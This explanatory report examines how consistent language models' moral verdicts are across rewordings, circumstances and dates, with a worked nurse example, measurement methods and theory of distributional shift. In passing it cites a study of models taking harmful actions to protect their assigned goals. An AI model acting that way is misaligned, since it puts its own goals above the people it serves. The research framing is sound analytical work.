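# Consistency of AI Moral Judgement under Distributional Shift, and Checks for Unexplained Reversals

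## How a language model gives a moral verdict

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces a reply one token at a time. People ask these assistants moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to tell a particular lie, and usually get an answer. In this report, the model's verdict is the moral judgement that a reader takes from such an answer, and the scenario is the situation described in the question.

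Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague forgot to order a patient's multivitamin. No harm resulted, and the nurse asks an AI assistant whether to report the error. The clinical incident scale in *Identifying Harm Events in Clinical Care through Medical Narratives* (2017) puts an omitted multivitamin in category C, for errors that reached the patient but were unlikely to cause harm. This is well below the categories for permanent harm and death. Recording small errors may still help a ward prevent larger ones, though a report may also hurt a colleague over a trivial mistake.

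The nurse's question can change in its wording, in its circumstances, or only in its date.

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Should I report it?" | "Should I let it go?" |
| Circumstance | The colleague has a clean record | The colleague has made the same slip twice before this month |
| Date of asking | The question in March | The same question, word for word, in September |

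The two wordings describe the same decision, so a model that answers yes to one should answer no to the other. Earlier slips may be a good reason to report, but a new date alone is not, though the hospital may, for example, have introduced a new rule in between.

How much do current models' verdicts shift when the wording, circumstances or date changes, and does anything about the case justify the shift? How can someone who repeats the same questions over months detect that a verdict has changed, distinguish the change from chance variation, and test whether a reason explains it?

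### Where the verdicts come from

A language model's moral answers come from its training; developers do not write them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when its predictions are wrong. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then refines it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example replies. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for some replies and penalized for others, often according to what people preferred. Developers also keep adjusting their systems after release, so the system offered under a given name may change between March and September.

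Much moral structure is already present after pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven base models and their seven post-trained counterparts, recording the numbers inside each network as it processed a text. For each of five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), they found a direction in those numbers that distinguished it from the others, and the directions agreed with human labels of Reddit posts. The base models already had this structure, and post-training altered parts of it. Pushing the numbers along one of the directions also shifted the models' moral answers, which is better evidence than correlation alone that the answers depend on these directions.

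Models may also learn bad habits from pretraining text. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) describes, for a general audience, a survey in which 11 of 28 models preferred faking a foul in basketball to playing fairly. Shi and Scherrer guess that the training text contains many examples of people faking fouls.

Post-training strongly affects which position a model takes. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on 550 contested questions at intervals during post-training. When one base model was trained on logs of real chatbot conversations, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all in the first tenth of the training steps. When the same base model was trained instead on synthetic task instructions, it became hardly more neutral and 15 points more supportive of immigration.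 Later training on people's preferences changed the models' positions little, because the preferred and rejected replies in the standard datasets took almost the same positions. When the researchers built pairs of replies that clearly disagreed, preference training also shifted the models' positions.

A model can also end up more one-sided than the material it learned from. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built training sets from survey questions on which two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of answers from each group. When the models answered directly, they gave the majority view more often than it appeared in the training data. When they wrote out some reasoning first, the split stayed close to the original mixture. Both studies concern political and social opinions in models far smaller than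 the leading commercial ones, so applying their results to the nurse's question takes some extrapolation.

It is hard to trace a particular verdict to particular training texts. In a case study, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases from the model's answers. Matches were sparse and came mostly from the model's explanations rather than its final decisions. Finding out what verdict a model will give therefore usually requires prompting it.

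### Why one reply is not enough

Asking once does not settle the matter, because the reply depends partly on chance. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software makes a weighted random draw, a process that *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) sets out. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draw favours the likelier tokens. If the model gives token *i* the score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the token's probability is

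$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a model can answer the nurse's question with one of two tokens, and at temperature 1 "report" has probability 0.75 and "ignore" has 0.25. The odds of "report" are three to one. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to nine to one, so the model picks "report" 90 per cent of the time. Doubling it from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the original odds, and "report" drops to about 63 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "report" approaches 1.

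At temperature 1, four nurses with the same question could easily get different advice from an unchanged model. A single answer of "report" is also weak evidence of how consistently the model gives that answer, since a model that gives it 55 per cent of the time will often produce it, as will one that gives it 99 per cent of the time. A verdict is therefore better understood as a distribution over answers than as a single reply. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning is sampled too, so separate runs may reach opposite conclusions even if each looks certain by the end.

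On ordinary servers, setting the temperature to zero removes most of the chance variation in a model's output, but not all of it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 responses, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers and so how it rounds them. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. Fixing the order of addition made all 1,000 responses identical but slowed the model down. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding differences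 matter little for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and much more for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Verdict tokens fall in that middle range when the model's probability is split fairly evenly between verdicts.

### Turning a reply into a verdict

To count a model's verdicts, researchers need a rule for turning each reply into a judgement. They use a forced choice, a rating scale, or free text that a second model scores.

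In a forced choice, the prompt lists the options, say A for reporting the error and B for leaving it, and allows only a letter in reply. A researcher who can see the model's next-word probabilities does not need to sample a reply. One experiment in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses an unfinished sentence, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and subtracts the total probability of 14 disapproving next words from that of 14 approving ones. This takes little compute and gives an exact score, but the score may reflect only a small share of what the model would write. When the sentence stopped at "is" and had no introduction, evaluative words of any kind took only 2 to 16 per cent of the probability in one small model. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes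 that first-token probabilities can also differ from the answer a model gives when it writes freely.

When a model must choose from a closed list of answers, the list limits which verdicts it can give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing abstract values, and the models did so in 48 to 100 per cent of cases. A strict two-way choice would have recorded a preference every time. *EMR* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system, includes an exam question in which a trainee surgeon accidentally cuts a tendon and repairs it, and the senior surgeon wants the mistake left out of the record because it will not harm the patient. The four permitted answers do not include going along with this, so a model could not choose that option even if it favoured it.

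The letters and words used for the answer options influence the verdict independently of the moral question. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that in a yes/no question, each verdict coincides with a particular word and position. If a model tends to pick the first option, it will seem to favour reporting whenever reporting is listed first.

A rating scale allows for degrees of wrongness. In one prompt from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models rate how wrong it is for a girl to laugh at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). For most of the models, the score is the average of ten replies. However, a model may favour one end of a scale regardless of the question. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement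 Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a standard personality test to 56 models and attributed 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between them to this tendency, compared with 9 to 16 per cent among people. Five models gave the same number to every item. The study measured personality and attitudes to risk, not morals, but a similar tendency could make a model look stern or lenient when it is neither. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews other studies in which models bunched their scores in the middle of the scale when grading texts.

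Huang's partial solution is to have the model rate the acceptability of both the act and its opposite from 0 to 1, in separate conversations, and subtract the second rating from the first. Suppose reporting gets 0.8 and keeping quiet gets 0.3, a difference of 0.5. A model that adds 0.1 to every rating would give 0.9 and 0.4, so the difference would still be 0.5. The average difference over many versions of the question estimates the model's stance, which is its underlying leaning on the scenario.

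Free text comes closest to what the nurse sees. The model answers in its own words, and a second model records which side the reply took. These replies often discuss several considerations before reaching a verdict. In an example from *OMIT the Action* (2026), a doctor's colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients free of charge. The model's answer discusses the principles of doing good and avoiding harm before it "leans towards not reporting". The second model has to classify whether leaning counts as a verdict. If its instructions include no category for undecided replies, it will record decisions that the first model didn't make, much as a forced choice does.

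The method can work well when it includes such a category and the model is asked to state a decision. Huang collected 23,035 free-text replies on classic dilemmas, and both scoring models classified 97.5 per cent of them as committing to one course of action. The two scorers agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies that both had scored, and never assigned the same reply to opposite sides. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), however, a strong model that had to pick the better of two outputs changed 14.7 per cent of its choices when their order was swapped. The results may differ so much because picking the better output requires the scorer to make its own judgement, while Huang's scorers only had to record the decision in each reply.

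Changing a question's format can replace one distortion with another. *GYROval* (2026) applies this warning from human survey research to language models. The alternative is to ask the question in several ways and average the answers.

### The marginal action likelihood

The standard way of averaging comes from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In about half of the scenarios one action was plainly better, and in the rest neither was. The researchers asked about each scenario in three ways: the model had to answer A or B, repeat the action it would take, or say yes or no when asked if it preferred the first action to the second. They put the actions in both orders for each question form, making six versions, and gave each version to the model five or ten times at temperature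 1, in a fresh conversation each time.

The share of replies to one version that choose an action estimates the *action likelihood* for that version. The *marginal action likelihood* is the average of these shares over all versions. In symbols, for action $a$ and scenario $x$,

$$p(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p(a \mid z(x))\, p(z),$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of versions, $z(x)$ is the scenario put in version $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight of that version.

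In a simplified example, the nurse's question has only two wordings, weighted equally, and the model answers each one ten times. It recommends reporting in 9 of the 10 replies to the first wording and 6 of the 10 replies to the second. The marginal action likelihood of reporting is therefore (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. This figure is rough because there are so few replies. If the replies are independent, its standard error is about 0.09.

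The analyst chooses the weights, as Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody knows how often real users choose each wording. They weighted all forms equally. With the same replies, the figure would be 0.84 if four in five nurses used the first wording and 0.66 if four in five used the second. The average also hides differences between wordings. A model that recommends reporting 10 times out of 10 under one wording and 5 times out of 10 under the other also scores 0.75, though its advice depends more on the phrasing.

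Researchers also need a rule for scoring refusals. Scherrer and colleagues told the models not to decline, dropped invalid replies, and entered 0.5 where a version of a scenario produced no valid reply. A value of 0.5 can therefore mean that a model was evenly split or that it would not answer, and readers can tell which only from the separate count of refusals.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, applied the same measure to 22 models, using three question forms, two orders and ten repetitions, or 60 replies per scenario. They found newer models more decided on the hard scenarios. Most of the 2023 models had a likelihood near 0.5 of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule, whereas the median likelihood was below 0.5 for 19 of the 22 models and below 0.25 for many recent releases.

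## What moral consistency requires

People use "consistency" for several relations between answers, and a model can satisfy one while failing another. For example, a model could choose the same action in all 60 of its replies to one of Sauter and Schirmer's scenarios, advising a nurse to report a missed multivitamin however the nurse words the question. It would still be inconsistent if it then advised another nurse to keep quiet about a missed vitamin D tablet.

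### Kinds of consistency

| Kind | A pair of answers that fails it |
|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question, asked twice on one day in the same words, gets "report it" and then "let it go" |
| Paraphrase | "Should I report it?" gets yes, and "Is filing a report the right thing to do?" gets no |
| Negation | "Should I report it?" gets yes, and so does "Should I let it go?" |
| Like cases | The model recommends reporting a missed multivitamin but not a missed vitamin D tablet |
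| Principle and verdict | The model endorses recording every error that reaches a patient, then recommends letting this one go |
| Time | The model recommends reporting in March and silence in September, by more than chance would explain |

Chance alone can make a model answer the same question differently on different runs. If a model recommends reporting with probability 0.75, two independent runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5 per cent. This rate is the noise floor. The disagreement rate between two wordings or two dates has to exceed it before it counts as evidence of anything other than chance.

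It is easy to design a bad test of whether a model handles negation consistently. "You ought to report it" conflicts with "you may let it go", but "you may report it" does not, because both acts can be acceptable. A researcher who asks whether each act is acceptable and gets two yeses has therefore found no contradiction. Answering yes to both "should you report it?" and "should you let it go?" is a contradiction, and a model that tends to agree will reliably give both answers, even though it would appear perfectly consistent when asked the same question repeatedly.

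*Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT, a research group on AI and normative theory, describes a 2024 experiment by Nunes and colleagues that tested whether models' abstract values match their verdicts on concrete cases. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered a questionnaire about abstract values and judged a set of concrete cases. The models' answers were about as consistent as people's within the questionnaire and within the set of cases. But their abstract answers accounted for only 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in their concrete judgements, against 17 to 38 per cent among people. Both models are now several generations old, though *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites newer work with a similar pattern. The human figure is also low, which is a reason not to demand a perfect match from models.

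Researchers define consistency differently. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), for example, also counts agreement between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. Of the kinds in the table, consistency across like cases depends most on the tester's own moral judgement. Repetition, paraphrase and negation each involve a single situation, but to test like cases someone has to decide that two situations are morally equivalent, such as those involving a multivitamin and a vitamin D tablet.

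Consistency also limits how verdicts may vary between cases that differ. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) defines a coherent policy as a mapping from situations to verdicts that stays steady while the morally relevant features do and responds when they change. If only the amount of harm increases, the verdict may stay the same or switch at some threshold, but it should not switch back, a property the paper calls monotonicity. A model violates monotonicity if it recommends reporting a missed multivitamin and a missed dose of insulin but not a missed blood-pressure tablet, which is more harmful than the first and less harmful than the second.

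Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran this sort of test on models' preferences between outcomes. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each step strengthening the feature that made the outcome worth choosing, and compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should pick the ladder's statement at least as often at each step as at the one before. GPT-5.4 did so on 41.3 per cent of the seven-step curves, one for each pairing of a ladder with an alternative, when it answered directly, and on 58.6 per cent when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini reached 74.3 per cent with reasoning. The standard is severe because a drop of one answer out of 20 between consecutive steps fails the whole curve.

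### The argument for like verdicts

The demand for like verdicts on like cases rests on a short argument.

1. Two verdicts may differ only where there is a morally relevant difference between the cases.
2. These two cases have no morally relevant difference.
3. So the verdicts on them should agree.

The first premise is a form of universalizability. R. M. Hare, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), held that the meaning of moral words commits anyone who judges that this nurse ought to report to the same judgement about any nurse in the same kind of situation. The kind has to be described in general terms, so the fact that the colleague is Sam cannot justify a different verdict, though the fact that the colleague is a friend might, if friendship would count in the same way for everyone else's friends.

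Consistency also matters for practical reasons. Ajayi and colleagues argue that nobody can trust an agent whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in the next, even if each choice is reasonable on its own. Consistency matters for fairness as well. If two nurses ask the same question and one gets a colleague into trouble by following advice the other never received, both nurses have grounds for complaint.

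### When more than one answer is defensible

Several objections to the first premise rest on the claim that verdicts can differ even when the cases do not. The simplest involves cases where either act is permissible. If nurses may either report a trivial slip or let it pass, it is not contradictory to recommend a report on Monday and silence on Tuesday.

The best reply distinguishes the act from the verdict, a difference that a forced choice would hide. If both acts are permissible, the correct verdict is "either is fine", and a consistent model should give it on both days. A model that tells one nurse she must report and another that she must not has made at least one false statement.

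Libert and colleagues count it as a fault when a model splits its choices evenly between two options, including when both are defensible. In one of their three simulated workplaces, an agent monitoring a chemical plant must decide whether to intervene in a leak without a manager's approval. They ran 25 versions of each scenario (five paraphrases at five levels of severity) 100 times on each of nine models, and gave models lower scores when their choices split nearly evenly. A model that always waits for a human counts as decisive, so caution does not lower its score. Paraphrasing alone changed the rate of one choice by as much as 99 percentage points.

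Penalizing unpredictability makes sense for an agent that can shut down a plant, but less so for one that gives advice about trivial slips. Chance is sometimes the fairer method. If two patients have an equal claim to the last dose of a drug, a model that always picks the patient named first is perfectly decisive but less fair than a coin toss. A model that always answers "draw lots" would be consistent, but it would still score lower on a test that counts only the final picks.

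Consistency is harder to assess in genuine dilemmas. Suppose the nurse has promised the colleague to say nothing and also has a duty to report. If both obligations hold and the nurse cannot meet both, a model could cite one today and the other tomorrow without misstating either. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that such conflicts do not show the underlying principles to be inconsistent, because a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible situation in which a person could obey all of them. She compared them to a simple card game in which black beats red and high beats low. The two rules conflict when a red ace is turned up against a black two, but players can follow both when no such pair comes up.

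Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that true statements are connected in a fairly simple web, which an AI model could reconstruct from patchy data. Queloz (2025) questions whether truths about values form a single system of this kind, because values often conflict.

The reply also follows from Marcus's argument. The two obligations are the same on Monday and on Tuesday, so a model that recognizes both should describe both each time, including what the nurse still owes to the side that loses. A model can be excused for finding no clean answer to a dilemma, but not for presenting one clean answer today and the opposite tomorrow. Models can also err in the other direction. A media release from Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which models recognized the structure of a dilemma and then resolved it in ways that did not fit the difficulty they had professed.

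Moral uncertainty supports a stable, hedged verdict rather than variation between replies. Suppose the considerations favour reporting by about 60 to 40, and a model recommends it in 60 replies out of 100. Each nurse sees only one reply, so 60 nurses get a firm yes, 40 get a firm no, and none of them learns that the question was close. A model that conveyed its uncertainty would tell all 100 nurses that the case is finely balanced, perhaps with a fixed tie-breaker such as "report when in doubt".

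Reasonable pluralism is John Rawls's term for the fact that reasonable people disagree about moral questions and will go on doing so. This disagreement doesn't excuse contradictions in one person's moral views, but a chat assistant serves millions of people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Haas and colleagues that a widely used model should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel. A model doing this well might give a Kantian and a utilitarian different advice about the same case.

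This defence has a limit that researchers can test. If a model draws on several sets of commitments, each of them should still be orderly. Wasson and colleagues asked five models, GPT-5.2 among them, which of two moral violations was worse, and checked whether the answers fitted a ranking. A ranking has to be transitive: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Switching between rankings also leaves a recognizable pattern. Any one ranking of three violations can agree with at most two of the statements "A is worse than B", "B is worse than C" and "C is worse than A", so in any mixture of rankings

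$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2,$$

where $P(A \succ B)$ is the share of answers that call A worse than B. A model that gives each of the three answers 80 per cent of the time reaches 2.4, and no mixture of rankings could produce that.

Each model answered 12 sets of comparisons, for a total of 60. The majority answers fitted a single ranking in 36 sets, but only eight of those had at least 90 per cent agreement on every pair. A mixture of rankings could account for 13 sets. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the point where it broke down, in 26 of the 30 cases where the two orders were compared. Wasson and colleagues took these figures from first-token probabilities with reasoning switched off, so models that reason before answering may be more consistent. In these results, pluralism explains little of the inconsistency. The researchers also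 note that passing these tests would not prove moral competence, since a process with no moral content can produce a consistent ranking.

### Whether two cases are really alike

The second premise, that the two cases have no morally relevant difference, is often the weaker one. Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. A colleague's clean record usually favours leniency. If the record is clean only because the ward never writes anything down, it no longer favours leniency and may become a reason to report. On this view, a checklist of relevant features cannot show that two cases are alike, because any further detail may change how the listed features count.

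This is a serious objection to tests that compare different cases. It has less force against tests that reword or exactly repeat one case, because the details of the situation stay the same. Dancy's view still requires a reason for verdicts to differ, so two situations identical in every respect call for the same verdict. Particularism shifts the job of explaining from the tester to the model. A tester cannot prove that a multivitamin and a vitamin D tablet are morally equivalent, but a model that treats them differently should be able to name the difference, and people can then judge whether it matters.

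Even rewording a question can change the information it conveys. "Should I let it go?" may suggest that the nurse has already spoken to the colleague and is inclined to drop the matter. A model that picks up the hint is responding to weak evidence. Testers can reduce the problem by stating the relevant facts in every version, so that the model has less to infer from the phrasing.

### Consistency as a defeasible norm

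The objections weaken the demand for consistency but do not eliminate it. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues defend roughly this position in *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026). They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, inconsistency is sometimes justified and desirable. They propose treating consistency as a defeasible norm, one that applies unless a good enough reason overrides it. They would let a model depart from it only if recognizable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent.

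Suppose two nurses each ask a model whether to report a colleague, and it recommends reporting only the first nurse's colleague. If it explains that this colleague has made the same slip twice before, the difference in advice is both transparent and justified. If that was the model's reason but it doesn't say so, the advice may be sound, but neither nurse can check it. If it explains that the second nurse sounded upset about reporting a colleague, the difference is transparent but probably unjustified.

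Some kinds of moral consistency allow more exceptions than others. On a particularist view, similar cases often justify different verdicts. A stated principle may prove too crude, and then it is better to revise it than to follow it. Verdicts may also justifiably change over time, as new rules and facts arrive and people's views develop. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, distinguish legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning from those caused by inattention or bias, and want AI systems to follow only the legitimate ones. When the wording and the date are both the same, it is hard to think of anything but a fair lottery that would justify opposite verdicts.

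The proposal is a reason to doubt any benchmark that treats every inconsistency as a fault. *TrolleyBench* gives models yes/no dilemmas with clarifying and contradictory follow-ups. It scores both contradictions and the entropy of the answers, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and highest when its answers split evenly. A model that judges a dilemma evenly balanced but can only answer "yes" or "no" will get the worst entropy score, and a model that always gives the same answer will get the best, whatever that answer is. Clarifications can also add facts that should change the answer.

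*VAL-Bench* (2025) asks a model to support opposing views on a contested issue, such as whether sweatshops trap workers or lift them out of poverty, and uses a second model to measure how far the two replies agree. It treats a model that goes along with both requests as misaligned. But a debate coach who writes the best case for each side has not changed their mind. The benchmark's approach still has some merit, because a user who asks for one side sees only that side and may mistake it for the model's considered view. Whether the replies are a fault depends on whether the model presents them as advocacy or as its own judgement, which an agreement score alone cannot measure.

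On Stenseke and colleagues' account, a benchmark would have to record the reason along with the verdict and then assess the reason. They recommend process-focused approaches and sketch a benchmark format. MoReBench is an existing example of the general approach, and Scale Labs presents it as a test of reasoning in situations where several conclusions may be defensible. It contains 1,000 scenarios, and according to MINT, experts wrote 23,018 criteria for scoring the reasoning. Models met 77.5 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5 per cent of those on logical reasoning.

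A fluent model can produce a plausible reason for any verdict. If a stated reason is enough to excuse an inconsistency, the norm may end up excusing every inconsistency, so testers have to check the reason. If a model cites a colleague's earlier mistakes, for example, the tester can remove them from the scenario and see whether the verdict changes.

### Applying one ethical framework

Pluralism would allow a model to use different ethical frameworks with different users, but not to misapply the one it is using. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) set out to measure such misapplication in *Incoherent by Design?*. They wrote four scenarios: lying to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death, dividing a library budget, choosing between a children's palliative wing and a screening clinic, and dismissing a remorseful employee. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three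 in the language of each framework: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; and virtue ethics, which looks to the character of the person acting. Three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters each answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 replies.

Gemini-based agents and human annotators then translated the replies into modal logic, a notation for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers checked each pair of replies within a set of three for conflicts and report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent.

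That figure comes from one scenario, the lie to the mother, under deontological prompts, where seven of the nine pairs conflicted. Across the whole study, the results for each model and scenario add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or 18 per cent.

| Prompts | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
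| Utilitarian | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

Even 18 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how often the models changed their verdicts. In the researchers' worked example about the mother, one prompt describes the lie as a violation of a universal duty and includes the question of whether "this" is morally correct. Another describes telling the truth as rigid rule-following and includes the same question, so the question is about lying in one prompt and telling the truth in the other. Llama gave similar replies to both, saying that compassion might justify the lie. One reply added that this depended on motives and consequences, and the other that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers counted the pair as a conflict because these conditions differed.

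The library prompts have a different problem, which is that the facts change between them. In one, funding small branches would create a massive gain in utility, and in another, an even split would reduce library use across the city. For a utilitarian these facts are morally relevant, so a change of verdict could be right. Nokhiz and colleagues suggest that shifting utilities in the prompts may explain some of the conflicts. The models also answered each prompt only once, so there is no measure of how often their verdicts would change by chance. The research question is a good one, but answering it would require holding the facts and the act constant, varying only the wording, and repeating every prompt.

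### Consistency without correctness

A model can be perfectly consistent and still give dangerous advice. A model that followed the rule "never report an error that nobody else has noticed" would recommend silence about an unnoticed insulin overdose as well as the multivitamin error. It would give the same advice in every run, wording and month. It would answer no to "Should I report it?" and yes to "Should I let it go?", and it would state the rule accurately if asked for its principle.

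The rule even passes most tests of how verdicts respond to rising harm. Its reporting rate stays at zero and so never falls, which satisfies the requirement used by Ajayi and colleagues. It is also stable, monotonic and decisive as Libert and colleagues define those terms. Only their fourth condition could catch it, by testing whether the model chooses an option once enough facts have been added to the scenario that everyone affected prefers it and every authority permits it. They call this condition their framework's only normative commitment. A purely structural test needs such a commitment because the bad rule would otherwise pass.

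Comparing verdicts with an answer key would catch the rule at once, and most researchers do this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence. Fifty-two compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Twenty-eight tested consistency across similar scenarios or repeated queries, and ten assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds.

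Snoswell and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on reference answers. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, except in extreme cases, and that turning their judgements into one right answer requires a method of pooling them. Different methods give different results, and the pooled judgements may themselves be inconsistent. Suppose three ethicists rank the nurse's options as follows.

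| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | Report | Talk to the colleague | Let it go |
| Second ethicist | Talk to the colleague | Let it go | Report |
| Third ethicist | Let it go | Report | Talk to the colleague |

Each ethicist's preferences are consistent, but two of the three prefer reporting to talking, two prefer talking to letting it go, and two prefer letting it go to reporting. A model trained to match the majority on each pair would learn circular preferences. Pooling answers can also hide inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking of moral principles, but that ranking matched none of the separate sets.

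Snoswell and colleagues propose the standard that people in a plural society apply to one another, rather than requiring a right answer. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, and is consistent across morally similar situations, and its mistakes are reasonable. People can predict such an agent well enough to cooperate with it, even if they disagree with it. The bad rule about unnoticed errors fails this standard because its verdict on the insulin overdose is outside any acceptable range.

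Somebody still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, which seems to bring back a right answer at the edges. But people agree much more widely that a nurse must not hide an insulin overdose than they do about a multivitamin. The requirement for justification may be harder to meet. Thirty-three of the 69 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the justification had produced the verdict.

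Even without an answer key, consistency gives some information about correctness. Suppose each question in a test has one right answer, yes or no, and a model answers two equivalent versions of it. Whenever the two verdicts disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If 20 per cent of pairs disagree, at least 10 per cent of all verdicts are wrong. The true figure may be much higher, because both verdicts in a matching pair can be wrong. Removing the disagreements, for instance by training the model to be consistent, may therefore leave the model with the wrong verdict as easily as the right one.

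A model can also be too rigid and too changeable at once. MINT describes a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues of 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time, and such strong preferences persisted even when the researchers spelled out bad consequences. Yet state-of-the-art models of the time gave the same answer only 60 to 80 per cent of the time when the same dilemma was formulated differently.

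## Whether trained judgement carries over to new situations

Developers can train and test a model on only a small sample of the cases that people will later bring to it. A model that gives good advice about medication errors on ordinary wards may or may not do so in intensive care, after professional opinion changes, or when a robot rather than a human colleague misses a dose. These are different kinds of change, and testing a model on one gives only weak evidence of how it will handle the others.

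### Three forms of distributional shift

Distributional shift is a difference between the cases in a system's training or testing and the cases it meets in use. In the standard notation, $x$ is a case and $y$ is the verdict that people accept on it. The distribution $p(x)$ gives how often each kind of case comes up. The conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each accepted verdict on a given case, and it is a probability because informed people may disagree. Both describe the world outside the model, whereas an action likelihood describes the model's own replies. Their product is the joint distribution of cases and verdicts,

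$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x),$$

and a shift has taken place when this distribution is different in use from what it was in training.

In the first form, called covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose nine in ten test questions concern trivial slips and the rest concern serious errors, and the model gives the accepted verdict on 98 per cent of the trivial cases and 60 per cent of the serious ones. Its test accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 94.2 per cent. If an intensive care unit then adopts the model, and half of the questions there concern serious errors, accuracy drops to 79 per cent, although neither the model nor the accepted verdict on any case has changed.

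In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same question comes to have a different accepted answer. For example, nurses may have long accepted that a missed multivitamin can go unreported, but later come to see every unreported error as a breach of duty. A model that repeats its old verdict will then disagree with the nurses it advises. Whether the model is also mistaken depends on whether the nurses' new view is better than their old one, which $p(y \mid x)$ does not measure.

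In the third form, cases have features or combinations of features that never appeared in training, so $p_{\text{train}}(x) = 0$ but $p_{\text{use}}(x) > 0$. For example, a dispensing robot skips the multivitamin, so there is no colleague to protect or blame. Or the training examples include errors by friends and fatal errors, but no fatal error by a friend. This is formally an extreme case of covariate shift, but it deserves separate treatment because developers can correct for a changed mix of cases by giving rare ones more weight, which doesn't work for cases missing from the training data.

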